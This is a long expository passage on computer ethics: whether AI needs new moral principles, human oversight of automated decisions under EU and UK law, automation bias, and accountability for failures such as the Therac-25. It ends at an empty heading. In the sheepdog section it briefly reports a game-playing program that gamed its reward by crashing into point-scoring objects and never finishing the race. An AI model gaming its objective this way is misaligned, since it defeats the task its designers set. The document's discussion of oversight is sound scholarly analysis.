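The claim that the control of computers is morally distinct could mean that it requires a *new principle*. Environmental philosophers arguably proposed one when they claimed that a forest matters for its own sake, not only for the people who use it. The claim could also mean that an old principle needs a *new application*, as when lawyers extended copyright to software. Or it could mean that computers make a *difference of degree* large enough to change what people can do. Lecture slides from the University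 of Warwick give the example of finding out about someone you have just met. People could always ask around, but computers let them learn so much more that the ethics of looking someone up may change.

A bureaucracy, a market and a trained animal also act without moment-to-moment direction, so they help to show which of these meanings fits.

In a bureaucracy, a minister does not direct each clerk. The clerks apply written rules to people she will never meet, and whoever designs their forms builds in values, much as Moor's programmers did. The abruptness that Dijkstra noticed also occurs in law. Changing one word in Australia's benefits statute, for example, made the automatic cancellations unlawful. Delegation itself is an "ancient device for getting business done", a phrase quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (2025).

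The principle that people who delegate decisions should keep an eye on the results is therefore not new. But it needs a new application, because clerks do some of the watching themselves. Suppose 20 clerks go on using an old form after the law has changed, and each has a one in ten chance of noticing the conflict. The chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or about 88 per cent. It would be lower in practice, because clerks who trained together tend to miss the same things. An ordinary program that replaced all 20 would have no chance of noticing, so the minister would have to give somebody that job.

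Nobody directs a market. One of Maner's examples was the fall of about 4.6 per cent in the Dow Jones average of American share prices on 11 September 1986. Traders' computers constantly compared the price of shares with the price of contracts to buy them later, and alerted the traders when the gap was wide enough to yield a profit. Maner conceded that anyone could do these sums on a scratch pad, but the opportunity would have gone by the time they finished. Still, the analysts he cited thought that computers had accelerated the fall, not started it. In October 1929, before traders had computers, the Dow fell by more than 11 per cent on each of two successive trading days.

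This difference is one of degree, but it is important. Officials once had time to discuss whether to close an exchange, but nobody had time for that in the last seconds before the Chicago pause of 2010. In one respect, though, a computer is easier to control than a market, because a firm can usually switch off its trading program.

The closest comparison for a learned model is a sheepdog. A shepherd trains a dog by reward and correction, cannot inspect its reasons, and sends it to work some distance away. Dogs also exploit badly chosen rewards. One that gets a biscuit for every stick it brings back might learn to bite a stick in two. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by repeatedly crashing into objects that earned it points, and never finished the race.

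Maner would reject this analogy because a dog is not a machine, but it's hard to see why that difference should matter morally. Himma's paper allows for a better description, using a version of the uniqueness claim in which computers have moral properties that living things may share but no other non-living artefact has.

The duty to restrain a dangerous animal carries over to a model, but experience with animals is a poor guide to how much restraint is enough. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know roughly how they go wrong. A dog that has been gentle with fifty lambs will probably be gentle with the next one. The classifier that took huskies for wolves because of the snow made a kind of mistake that no dog trainer would expect. A shepherd also trains each dog separately, whereas a company can run a million copies of one model, and they may all make the same mistake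 on the same day.

None of these comparisons shows a need for a new moral principle. Maner might answer that the combination causes the trouble. A single AI system can handle a million cases, as a bureaucracy does, act as fast as a trading program, and have learned behavior that nobody can inspect. The usual safeguards are harder to combine. An appeal that takes three months gives some protection against a slow official, but not against a program that can repeat its mistake a million times before the hearing. So Maner may be right that no single analogy is good enough. But this would mainly give engineers and legislators new work, and they could still judge the results by old principles.

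### What AI agents add

Gabriel and colleagues, who all work at Google, call for a "new ethics" in their title, but most of what they recommend is familiar. They want logs of agents' actions, limits on what agents may do without permission, redress for people harmed by errors, and a ban on agents doing anything that would be illegal for their users. Existing law has sometimes been enough. When an Air Canada chatbot mistakenly offered a customer a cheaper bereavement fare, a tribunal held the airline to the promise.

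Gabriel and colleagues' best candidate for a new moral question is companionship. They point out that a relationship with a chatbot always involves a third party, the developer, whose goals may differ from the user's. In 2023 the company behind the chatbot Replika changed the underlying model and blocked erotic role play. Many users were reportedly devastated, and one compared the change to a lobotomy. The problem is not entirely new, because a care company can also take away a carer a patient has become attached to, but it could not change the personality of all its carers overnight.

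Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that most of what people call AI ethics is still the ethics of the humans who design AI. New kinds of questions would arise only if an AI had its own ethics, which Lu thinks would require it to derive its own moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found them inconsistent. According to Lu, current language models fail this standard, partly because they produce moral judgements by predicting the next piece of text. This is hard to reconcile with Lu's own view that what matters is what a system can do, not how it does it.

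If a machine met Lu's conditions, the people who overrode it might owe it a justification, whereas nobody owes a market a justification for intervening in it. Even this obligation would have a rough precedent, since armies already have to decide how to treat conscientious objectors.

In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) sorted the concerns raised in 33 peer-reviewed philosophy papers on AI agents into eight themes, including delegation and control. Several themes match principles that AI guidelines already share, such as responsibility, privacy and fairness. This overlap is only weak evidence for Johnson's view, because sorting papers under broad headings is likely to produce familiar ones.

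Cheong and colleagues give a more revealing example, an agent that writes software. When someone asks it to add a feature, the agent also decides how long the program will keep users' data, whether it will log personal details, and whether blind people will be able to use the new screen. A developer then approves the whole change, perhaps without noticing these decisions. These are Moor's invisible programming values, but in 1985 a programmer had written the code that contained them, and now there may be nobody to ask why a choice was made.

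Cheong and colleagues advise software teams to decide which choices an agent must refer to a person, keep each change small enough to review, and record who approved what. They leave open whether approving a large change counts as meaningful human control. A developer who can check 400 lines of code an hour would need ten hours to review 4,000 lines, which an agent might write in minutes.

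## Whether a human reviewer controls an automated decision

A developer who approves 4,000 lines of an AI agent's code in ten minutes has, at least formally, decided to run it. Many laws on automated decisions rely on the same arrangement, called *human oversight*, in which a person monitors a system or reviews its outputs and may override them. Researchers can partly test whether that person controls anything by counting how often reviewers notice wrong outputs and how often they replace correct outputs with wrong ones.

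### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

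Because the rule covers only "solely" automated decisions, a bank could try to avoid it simply by having a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held. It told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

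The court disagreed. A German judge had already found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on it in this way. Otherwise OQ could not have obtained an explanation of the refusal, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. A person's involvement at the bank therefore did not stop the score from counting as an automated decision. The court did not set a threshold, so it is unclear whether Article 22 would cover a score that a bank follows in, say, 80 per cent of cases.

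Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Since 5 February 2026, when the change took full effect, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance written with the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that review must be more than a token gesture and should be timely and competent.

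The same Act made automation easier by letting organisations leave most significant decisions entirely to software, provided they tell people and let them object, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, treating their decisions as entirely automated only if no person has an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence them. The operator with a light and a button, from the debate over weapons, has that opportunity, but hardly anyone would call her involvement meaningful.

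The EU's AI Act has a more detailed rule, currently set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers must design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's output, or overlook something the system failed to flag, despite contrary evidence. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it.

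These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Article 22 may also change, since the Commission proposed amending it in November 2025. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a draft from the member states' governments appeared to drop the proposal. However, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that negotiations on the GDPR were continuing in July 2026.

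*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough. Both questions concern how people behave when working with machines, which psychologists were studying long before the AI Act.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, studied people who ran automated industrial plants. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), she observed that designers automate a process because they consider people slow and unreliable, but leave people to do the tasks they don't know how to automate. In practice, people watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

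She thought people were badly suited to monitoring automated systems. Experiments had found that even a highly motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

Taking over is also difficult, because people lose skills they don't use. Someone who controls a furnace by hand every day knows how quickly it heats and what it does after a change of fuel. After five years of watching a computer do the job, the same person has to remember all this, probably when something unusual has already gone wrong. Bainbridge thought that the early automated plants relied on the skills of workers who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

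Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking a person to check a computer that was installed because it made better decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person cannot follow each decision and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training. She suggested practice on simulators, or letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift.

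Unlike an operator in a steelworks, a caseworker in a benefits office rarely has to take control within seconds, and she has a file to read. Attention is still a problem, because if 98 out of every 100 recommendations are right, she spends nearly all her time agreeing. Skill is also a problem if she learned the job after the software arrived and has never decided a case from the beginning.

### Errors of omission and commission

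Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the software at a benefits office might count a claimant's wages twice, and the clerk might not notice because no warning appeared. In an *error of commission*, a person follows the system's advice even though other evidence shows it is wrong. The software might recommend stopping a man's pension because it lists him as dead, and the clerk might stop it even though he telephoned her that morning.

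In "Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?" (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people miss events that a computer aid fails to report, and whether they follow the aid when it is wrong. Students watched gauges and responded to events in a simulated flight. Some also had a computer aid that told them when something needed attention. These students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to mention an event, they missed it about 41 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

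These were students with little training, and the experimenters staged the failures. But experts can be misled too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites dermatologists whose diagnoses became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. It also describes an experiment in which giving people a risk score did not make their decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened the racial disparity in those decisions.

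People can also rely on a system too little. In a 2018 study cited in *Data Governance*, Megan Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* concludes that people generally rely on systems both too much and too little, and that reviewers sometimes introduce errors into outputs that were accurate or fair. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would therefore reduce mistakes from relying too much on a system but probably increase mistakes from relying on it too little.

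### Overseers and discrimination

Lawmakers often want a human reviewer to catch discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to test whether reviewers do this (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

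The researchers began with 528 members of the public, who played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times, with advice from one of the models or with none, and received more money if a chosen applicant had done well.

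The professionals followed the generic model, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Without a model, they somewhat favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women. The fair model did not reduce bias based on nationality. The researchers had warned everyone who used the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Under Article 14, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, but in this study the warning was not enough to protect the applicants.

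However, the professionals in this experiment mostly ignored the models' advice. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow an algorithm, and not automation bias. The advice could still reverse the direction of the professionals' discrimination, because a small influence on every choice adds up over thousands of choices, even if no single one looks suspicious.

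*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, reports a much stronger influence. People screened CVs for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. When they had no recommendations, or the recommendations favoured no race, they chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, people favoured that group too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. The CVs were of similar quality, so people had little reason to resist the advice. The professionals in the Commission's study could base a choice on income or an interview, which may explain much of the difference. Both experiments were artificial, and the professionals in the Commission's study earned only a few euros each.

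Discrimination is also hard to see in a single case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, describes an imaginary system that learns from 1,000 earlier applicants and then scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100 per cent "fit". A reviewer who watches one woman's recording and sees a score of 62 can't tell whether a man who gave the same answers would have got 70. To find out, someone has to compare the scores of many men and women, which is a different task from approving scores one at a time.

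Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals afterwards. The interviewees tended to put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair. They also wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the research, recommends a system that also monitors the results, rather than relying on individual overseers alone.

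### Skill after exposure to AI

A medical study provides a test of Bainbridge's claim about lost skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. AI systems can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how the same doctors performed when the AI was off. According to The Decoder, they examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some before the centres adopted it and some after.

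Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of growth, in 28.4 per cent of these procedures. Afterwards they found one in 22.4 per cent, or about six fewer patients in every 100. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so the real effect could be quite small or very serious.

The study was observational, so something else, such as the doctors' workload, may have changed between the two periods. It covered only one AI system. The doctors may also have lost a habit rather than an ability. If they were used to waiting for a mark on the screen, they may have searched less carefully without one, and a few weeks of ordinary practice might correct this. The Decoder reports that experts recommended regular work without AI, much as Bainbridge had for plant operators.

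A doctor who is supposed to catch what the AI misses has to be able to find adenomas unaided, and that ability seems to have declined. A hospital that tested its doctors only before it installed the system would overestimate how well they can catch what it misses. The evidence does not show that patients are worse off when the AI is on.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship used Aegis, a computerised combat system that combined radar data, tracked aircraft and could guide missiles. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire.

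The US Navy's investigation into the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, suggests that the crew of the USS Vincennes misreported accurate computer data, although writers often present the case as one of sailors who trusted a computer too much. The ship's Aegis system recorded the airliner climbing, as it should have been. Members of the crew told Captain Rogers that it was descending towards the ship, and they identified it as an F-14 fighter. One of them had picked up a military identification signal, probably from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military planes shared. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and only about seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the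 data without realising it.

So the crew misread the computer's correct data, but the system's design made that mistake easier. The large screens showed the aircraft's position and course but not its altitude, which operators had to read from a small display. To tell whether the plane was climbing, they had to compare successive readings during a battle.

Rogers was trained, he had the authority to hold his fire, and the correct figures were on board. An official checking the ship against a list like the one in Article 14 might have approved it. But Rogers lacked a reliable summary of those figures and the time to ask for another. Wiener's comparison of times applies here, though a machine that nobody could understand did not cause the delay.

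Five years earlier, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had faced a similar choice. He was on duty on 26 September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles.

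Petrov could judge the computer's report because he knew things that had not come from the computer. A reviewer whose only source is the system's own output cannot judge it this way. Basing a policy on Petrov would still be unwise, because people remember him for turning out to be right, and another officer might have dismissed a real attack for the same reasons.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

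Suppose an agency's software makes 10,000 decisions in a month, of which 200 are wrong. A reviewer checks every decision and catches 30 per cent of the errors, correcting 60 and leaving 140. She also wrongly overturns 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions, which creates 98 new errors. After her review there are 238 errors instead of 200.

The reviewer may still seem vigilant if the agency reports only that she has changed 158 decisions. The agency would have to investigate those changes to learn that most of them did harm.

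The general rule is

errors after review = missed errors + correct decisions wrongly overturned

The outcome depends on how good the software is, as well as on the reviewer:

| Errors before review, out of 10,000 | Share of errors caught | Share of correct decisions wrongly overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30% | 1% | 238 |
| 200 | 30% | 0.5% | 189 |
| 200 | 60% | 1% | 178 |
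| 1,000 | 30% | 1% | 790 |
| 100 | 30% | 1% | 169 |

With bad software, the same reviewer is very useful and removes 210 errors out of 1,000. With good software she does damage, because there are few errors to find and many correct decisions to spoil. Review reduces the number of errors only when

share of errors caught ÷ share of correct decisions overturned > correct decisions ÷ wrong decisions

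In the first example, the right-hand side is 9,800 ÷ 200, or 49. The reviewer is only 30 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, which isn't enough. If the software made just 100 errors, she would need to be more than 99 times as likely. By Bainbridge's argument, she would probably get worse, because she would see fewer errors to learn from.

Counting errors gives each one the same weight, but some may be worse than others. If the software wrongly stops payments that people live on, and the reviewer's mistakes let some people keep a payment for a month too long, then her 60 corrections could easily outweigh her 98 new errors. They would if each error she corrects is more than about 1.6 times as serious as each one she adds. But the agency would have to say openly that it had accepted more errors in exchange for less serious ones.

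Choosing which cases she sees also helps. Suppose 500 people appeal, and their cases include 100 of the 200 errors. She now reviews only four correct decisions for every wrong one. At the same rates as before, she corrects 30 errors and adds four, so the total falls to 174. This supports giving people the right to contest a decision, which both the GDPR and the British Act protect, rather than having one person glance at every case. Appeals work only if people know that software decided their case and feel able to complain. Even then, people who have received too much money are unlikely to appeal.

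### Where review has helped

Real reviewers have sometimes done much better than the one in the example. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to score reports of possible child abuse, and call workers decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the model display some wrong scores. In "A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop" (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with the scores the model should have produced. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to override it. Like Petrov, they had other information, including what the caller had told them.

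By contrast, researchers reported in The Parliament Magazine that their participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after using the algorithm repeatedly and receiving an explanation of it. A reviewer can learn from an explanation how the system reached its answer, but the explanation may not include facts about the case that the system left out. The students who stopped trusting the husky classifier could at least see the snow in the photographs for themselves.

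The best evidence for combining human and automated judgement probably comes from breast cancer screening. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, half had the usual screening, in which two radiologists read every scan. For the other half, an AI system scored each scan, and normally only those with the highest scores went to two radiologists, while the rest went to one. Radiologists still decided whom to call back. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, and that radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group.

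This trial compared people working with AI to people working alone. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added. In-Mind reports that people and AI together rarely do better than the AI alone, and that involving people tends to make the results less accurate when the system exceeds human expertise. The trial does show that choosing which scans get a second look can matter more than having someone look at every scan twice.

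### Whether oversight rules can do harm

In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies from around the world. He drew on experiments like those above to argue that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. His more original argument was that rules requiring oversight can make things worse by giving legitimacy to systems that governments should not use at all.

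The imaginary benefits agency whose model flagged shift workers shows how this might happen. When a newspaper reports that the model has wrongly accused 100 honest people, the director answers that an official reviews every case. This satisfies the legislature, although the official sees only the words "irregular hours" and agrees with the model nearly every time. Without the official, the director would have had to defend the model. Green added that such a review can move the blame for a bad system onto the official.

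Green wanted to replace reliance on individual reviewers with what he called institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one and provide evidence that its proposed oversight would work. The public or its representatives could then examine the justification and reject it. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, which under most existing policies need only promise that a person will oversee the algorithm.

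Green's claim about people's abilities is well supported, though the call workers in Allegheny are an exception. His claim about legitimacy is harder to establish, because it depends on what governments would do without such rules. Some might abandon a flawed system, but others would run it with no reviewer. Britain's 2025 Act is evidence for the second possibility, since it allows many decisions to be made without a reviewer unless the person affected asks for one. A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of wrongful refusals is worth having if the alternative is no reviewer and the reviewer does little harm elsewhere. Green could accept this, because he objected to treating the reviewer as a sufficient safeguard, not to having one.

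In "Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem" (2019), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan examined the "control problem", the tendency of people to become complacent, over-reliant or too diffident when they supervise a reliable machine. They doubted that training or warnings could remove it. They argued that, except in special circumstances, organisations should not use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than people at that particular kind of decision. They considered it acceptable to rely on such an algorithm because a complacent supervisor who follows it will make fewer mistakes than she would by using her own judgement.

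The worst case, on this view, is a system that is right often enough to win people's trust but no better than they are at the task. A very unreliable system is less dangerous because its users soon stop relying on it. Zerilli and his colleagues preferred to divide the work so that nobody has to supervise a machine that outperforms them. For example, a tax office might let software match names to bank records and have an official judge whether a taxpayer's illness excuses a late return.

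This is sensible where people can measure what "better" means, but they often can't for decisions with fuzzy standards, in Moor's sense. An average can also hide a group for whom the system is much worse, as with the shift workers. This is presumably why Zerilli and his colleagues asked that the system be superior in each *subdomain* and not just overall. The comparison can also change after people have stopped practising. If doctors find fewer adenomas because they have worked with AI, the AI looks better by comparison even though it hasn't improved. Danaher would object that a more accurate system may still make decisions that citizens cannot dispute.

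Under all of these arguments, someone has to measure how well the people and the software perform together. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine wanted the AI Act to require tests of human oversight, and airports already run one. Screening machines occasionally add the image of a fake weapon to a real X-ray of a bag, and supervisors record whether the screener spots it. This measures how many threats screeners catch and gives them something to find, which partly addresses the problem of attention. A benefits agency could similarly put known errors into a caseworker's queue, and add correct decisions to see how many she wrongly overturns. She would need to know that the agency did this, and the agency would have to remove the test cases before they affected anyone.

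Even a caseworker who passed every test might have missed the fault in Australia's benefit software. Officials checked each case only for a reasonable excuse, so each one could look correct on its own. Finding the error required comparing the software with the amended statute, which no one had asked the reviewers to do.

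## Whether anyone remains responsible for what computers do

When the benefit software stopped matching the amended law, nobody at Australia's employment department had the job of comparing the two. People often say that nobody is to blame for a computer failure like this one. They may mean that many people share the blame and it is hard to tell how much belongs to each, or that no person deserves any.

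### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. It could fire a beam of electrons at a shallow tumour or convert the beam into X-rays to reach a deeper one. Hospitals installed eleven machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

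*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes an accident at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She went back and corrected the letter, pressed return through the remaining fields and started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", showing that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested. It often paused for trivial reasons, so she pressed "P" to proceed. The patient was alone in a shielded room where the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He had already felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the machine fired again. He died five months later, and simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180.

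The fault depended on timing, and a slow typist would probably never have triggered it. One part of the program read the prescription and set up the beam, which took about eight seconds, while another part positioned the equipment in the beam's path. If the operator corrected the mode during those seconds, only the second part picked up the change. The beam was then set for X-rays and the equipment for electrons, and the program did not check that they matched.

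AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction and said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, recalled that they also said AECL knew of no other such accidents, although a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, had suffered one the previous July. The hospital put the machine back into service. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction, and a second man received a fatal dose. She and Hager then worked through her keystrokes until they could produce the error at will.

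### Four barriers to accountability

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum discussed the Therac-25 in "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996). She identified four barriers to explain why people so often fail to step forward and answer for harm that involves a computer.

*Many hands* is the difficulty of saying who is responsible when many people contributed to an outcome. A single programmer wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, but many others were involved. Leveson and Turner report that AECL's engineers decided not to duplicate all the hardware safety devices of an earlier model, the Therac-20, and to rely more on software. The company left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis, yet put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion. Hospital staff treated a patient they could not see or hear.

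The Therac-20 had the same bug. At the University of Chicago, students who made unusual corrections at the keyboard kept blowing its fuses, but its protective circuits stopped the beam and nobody was hurt. So the programmer's mistake killed people only because others had removed a safeguard. It's hard to say how much blame each person deserves, but someone made each of these decisions and could have made a different one.

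Machine learning increases the number of people involved in building a system. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits the four barriers and points out that developers often build on models that another company trained, sometimes without a particular use in mind. If a bank adapts such a model to assess loans and it discriminates, the cause could lie in the original data, the bank's changes, or a mismatch between the two. The paper still describes tracing the harm as "an addressable technical challenge", provided people can find out who did what.

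The next barrier is the belief that *bugs* are inevitable, like bad weather, so nobody is at fault for them. Leveson and Turner agree that "there is always another software bug", but conclude that engineers who know software will fail have a duty to design machines that stay safe when it does.

The excuse is more plausible for learned models, because even a good one makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that its developers expect to be right 94 per cent of the time, and so wrong for about 60 of every 1,000 patients. If it were wrong for 120, chance would be a very poor explanation, and someone should have noticed that the model no longer suited the patients. Whoever decided that the expected error rate was acceptable should still answer for the 60.

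People also use the computer as a *scapegoat*. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helped cause the death but had no intentions, and on Johnson's view of moral agency, computers have none either. Leveson and Turner complain that most accounts of the Therac-25 accidents blamed "software error" without examining the organisational and managerial causes.

The last barrier is *ownership without liability*. Software companies claim every right over a program but disclaim responsibility for what it does, usually in the terms customers accept when they install it. AECL claimed proprietary rights to its software and refused to give hospitals the source code, even after the deaths. The law has begun to change. A European product liability directive adopted in 2024 treats software as a product, whose maker must compensate people injured by a defect even if the maker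 was not negligent. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

None of these barriers removes responsibility. AECL's staff assured hospitals that an overdose was impossible when they had too little evidence to say so. It is fair to hold someone responsible for that assurance even if they did not foresee the timing error.

### Matthias's argument

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, made the stronger claim that for some machines there is nobody to find. His reasoning can be set out in four steps:

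1. We can fairly blame a person for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it, which requires being able to predict what it will do.
2. When a machine goes on learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behaviour well enough to have this control.
3. We cannot fairly blame the machine.
4. So some machines will cause harms for which we can fairly blame nobody.

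Matthias begins with ordinary devices. A manual describes what a device will do, and so transfers control to the owner. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

A learning machine does not come with a complete manual. Matthias describes lifts in an office tower that adjust to the traffic, for instance by waiting on the 34th floor during a week-long conference there. They learn by trial and error, so errors are part of how they work rather than a sign of bad construction. If the lifts leave an executive stranded for half an hour and her company loses a deal, the manufacturer can say that they had changed their own settings since it installed them. Having a person check every decision often does not solve the problem. Another of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung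 cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, where the program would be unnecessary if a pathologist were available to check its results.

Many of today's models stop learning before their developers release them, so they do not rewrite their rules while in use. But the second step of Matthias's argument also holds if a model is too opaque for anyone to predict, and developers of large language models admit that their models often are. His critics mostly dispute the other steps or deny that control was ever lost.

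### People as supervisors

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that a self-driving car is a limited kind of agent, because it pursues goals and follows rules. But people choose its destination, write its rules, watch how it performs and can stop or update it. He therefore regards the car's driving as a collaboration in which people are in charge.

Nyholm compares an officer who deploys a military robot to an adult who robs a bank with a small child. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult starts the robbery and would give orders if necessary. We would hold the adult responsible, even though the child's movements are not entirely predictable, and Nyholm thinks the officer is responsible too. The difficult question is which of the people involved is *most* responsible. To answer it, he would ask who can stop the machine, who is best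 placed to observe it, whose preferences it follows, and who understands roughly how it works.

Google and Tesla took different positions on responsibility after crashes in 2016. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus, Google accepted some responsibility. When a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the Tesla, the company said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks Tesla's position makes sense if the driver really is supervising the car.

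People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, so a company can describe its customer as the supervisor while selling a product that makes supervision difficult. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a fatal crash from 2019, in which a driver using Autopilot had reached down for his phone. It assigned 67 per cent of the fault to him and 33 per cent to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about 243 million dollars, most of it in punitive damages. The jury was deciding legal fault, not moral blame, but it held both parties responsible for a car that was driving itself.

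Nyholm concedes that a real responsibility gap could appear if people lost control of a robot altogether. His argument therefore covers only machines that somebody can still stop or change, and Matthias's claim that there is a gap could still hold, but in fewer cases.

### The choice to use an unpredictable machine

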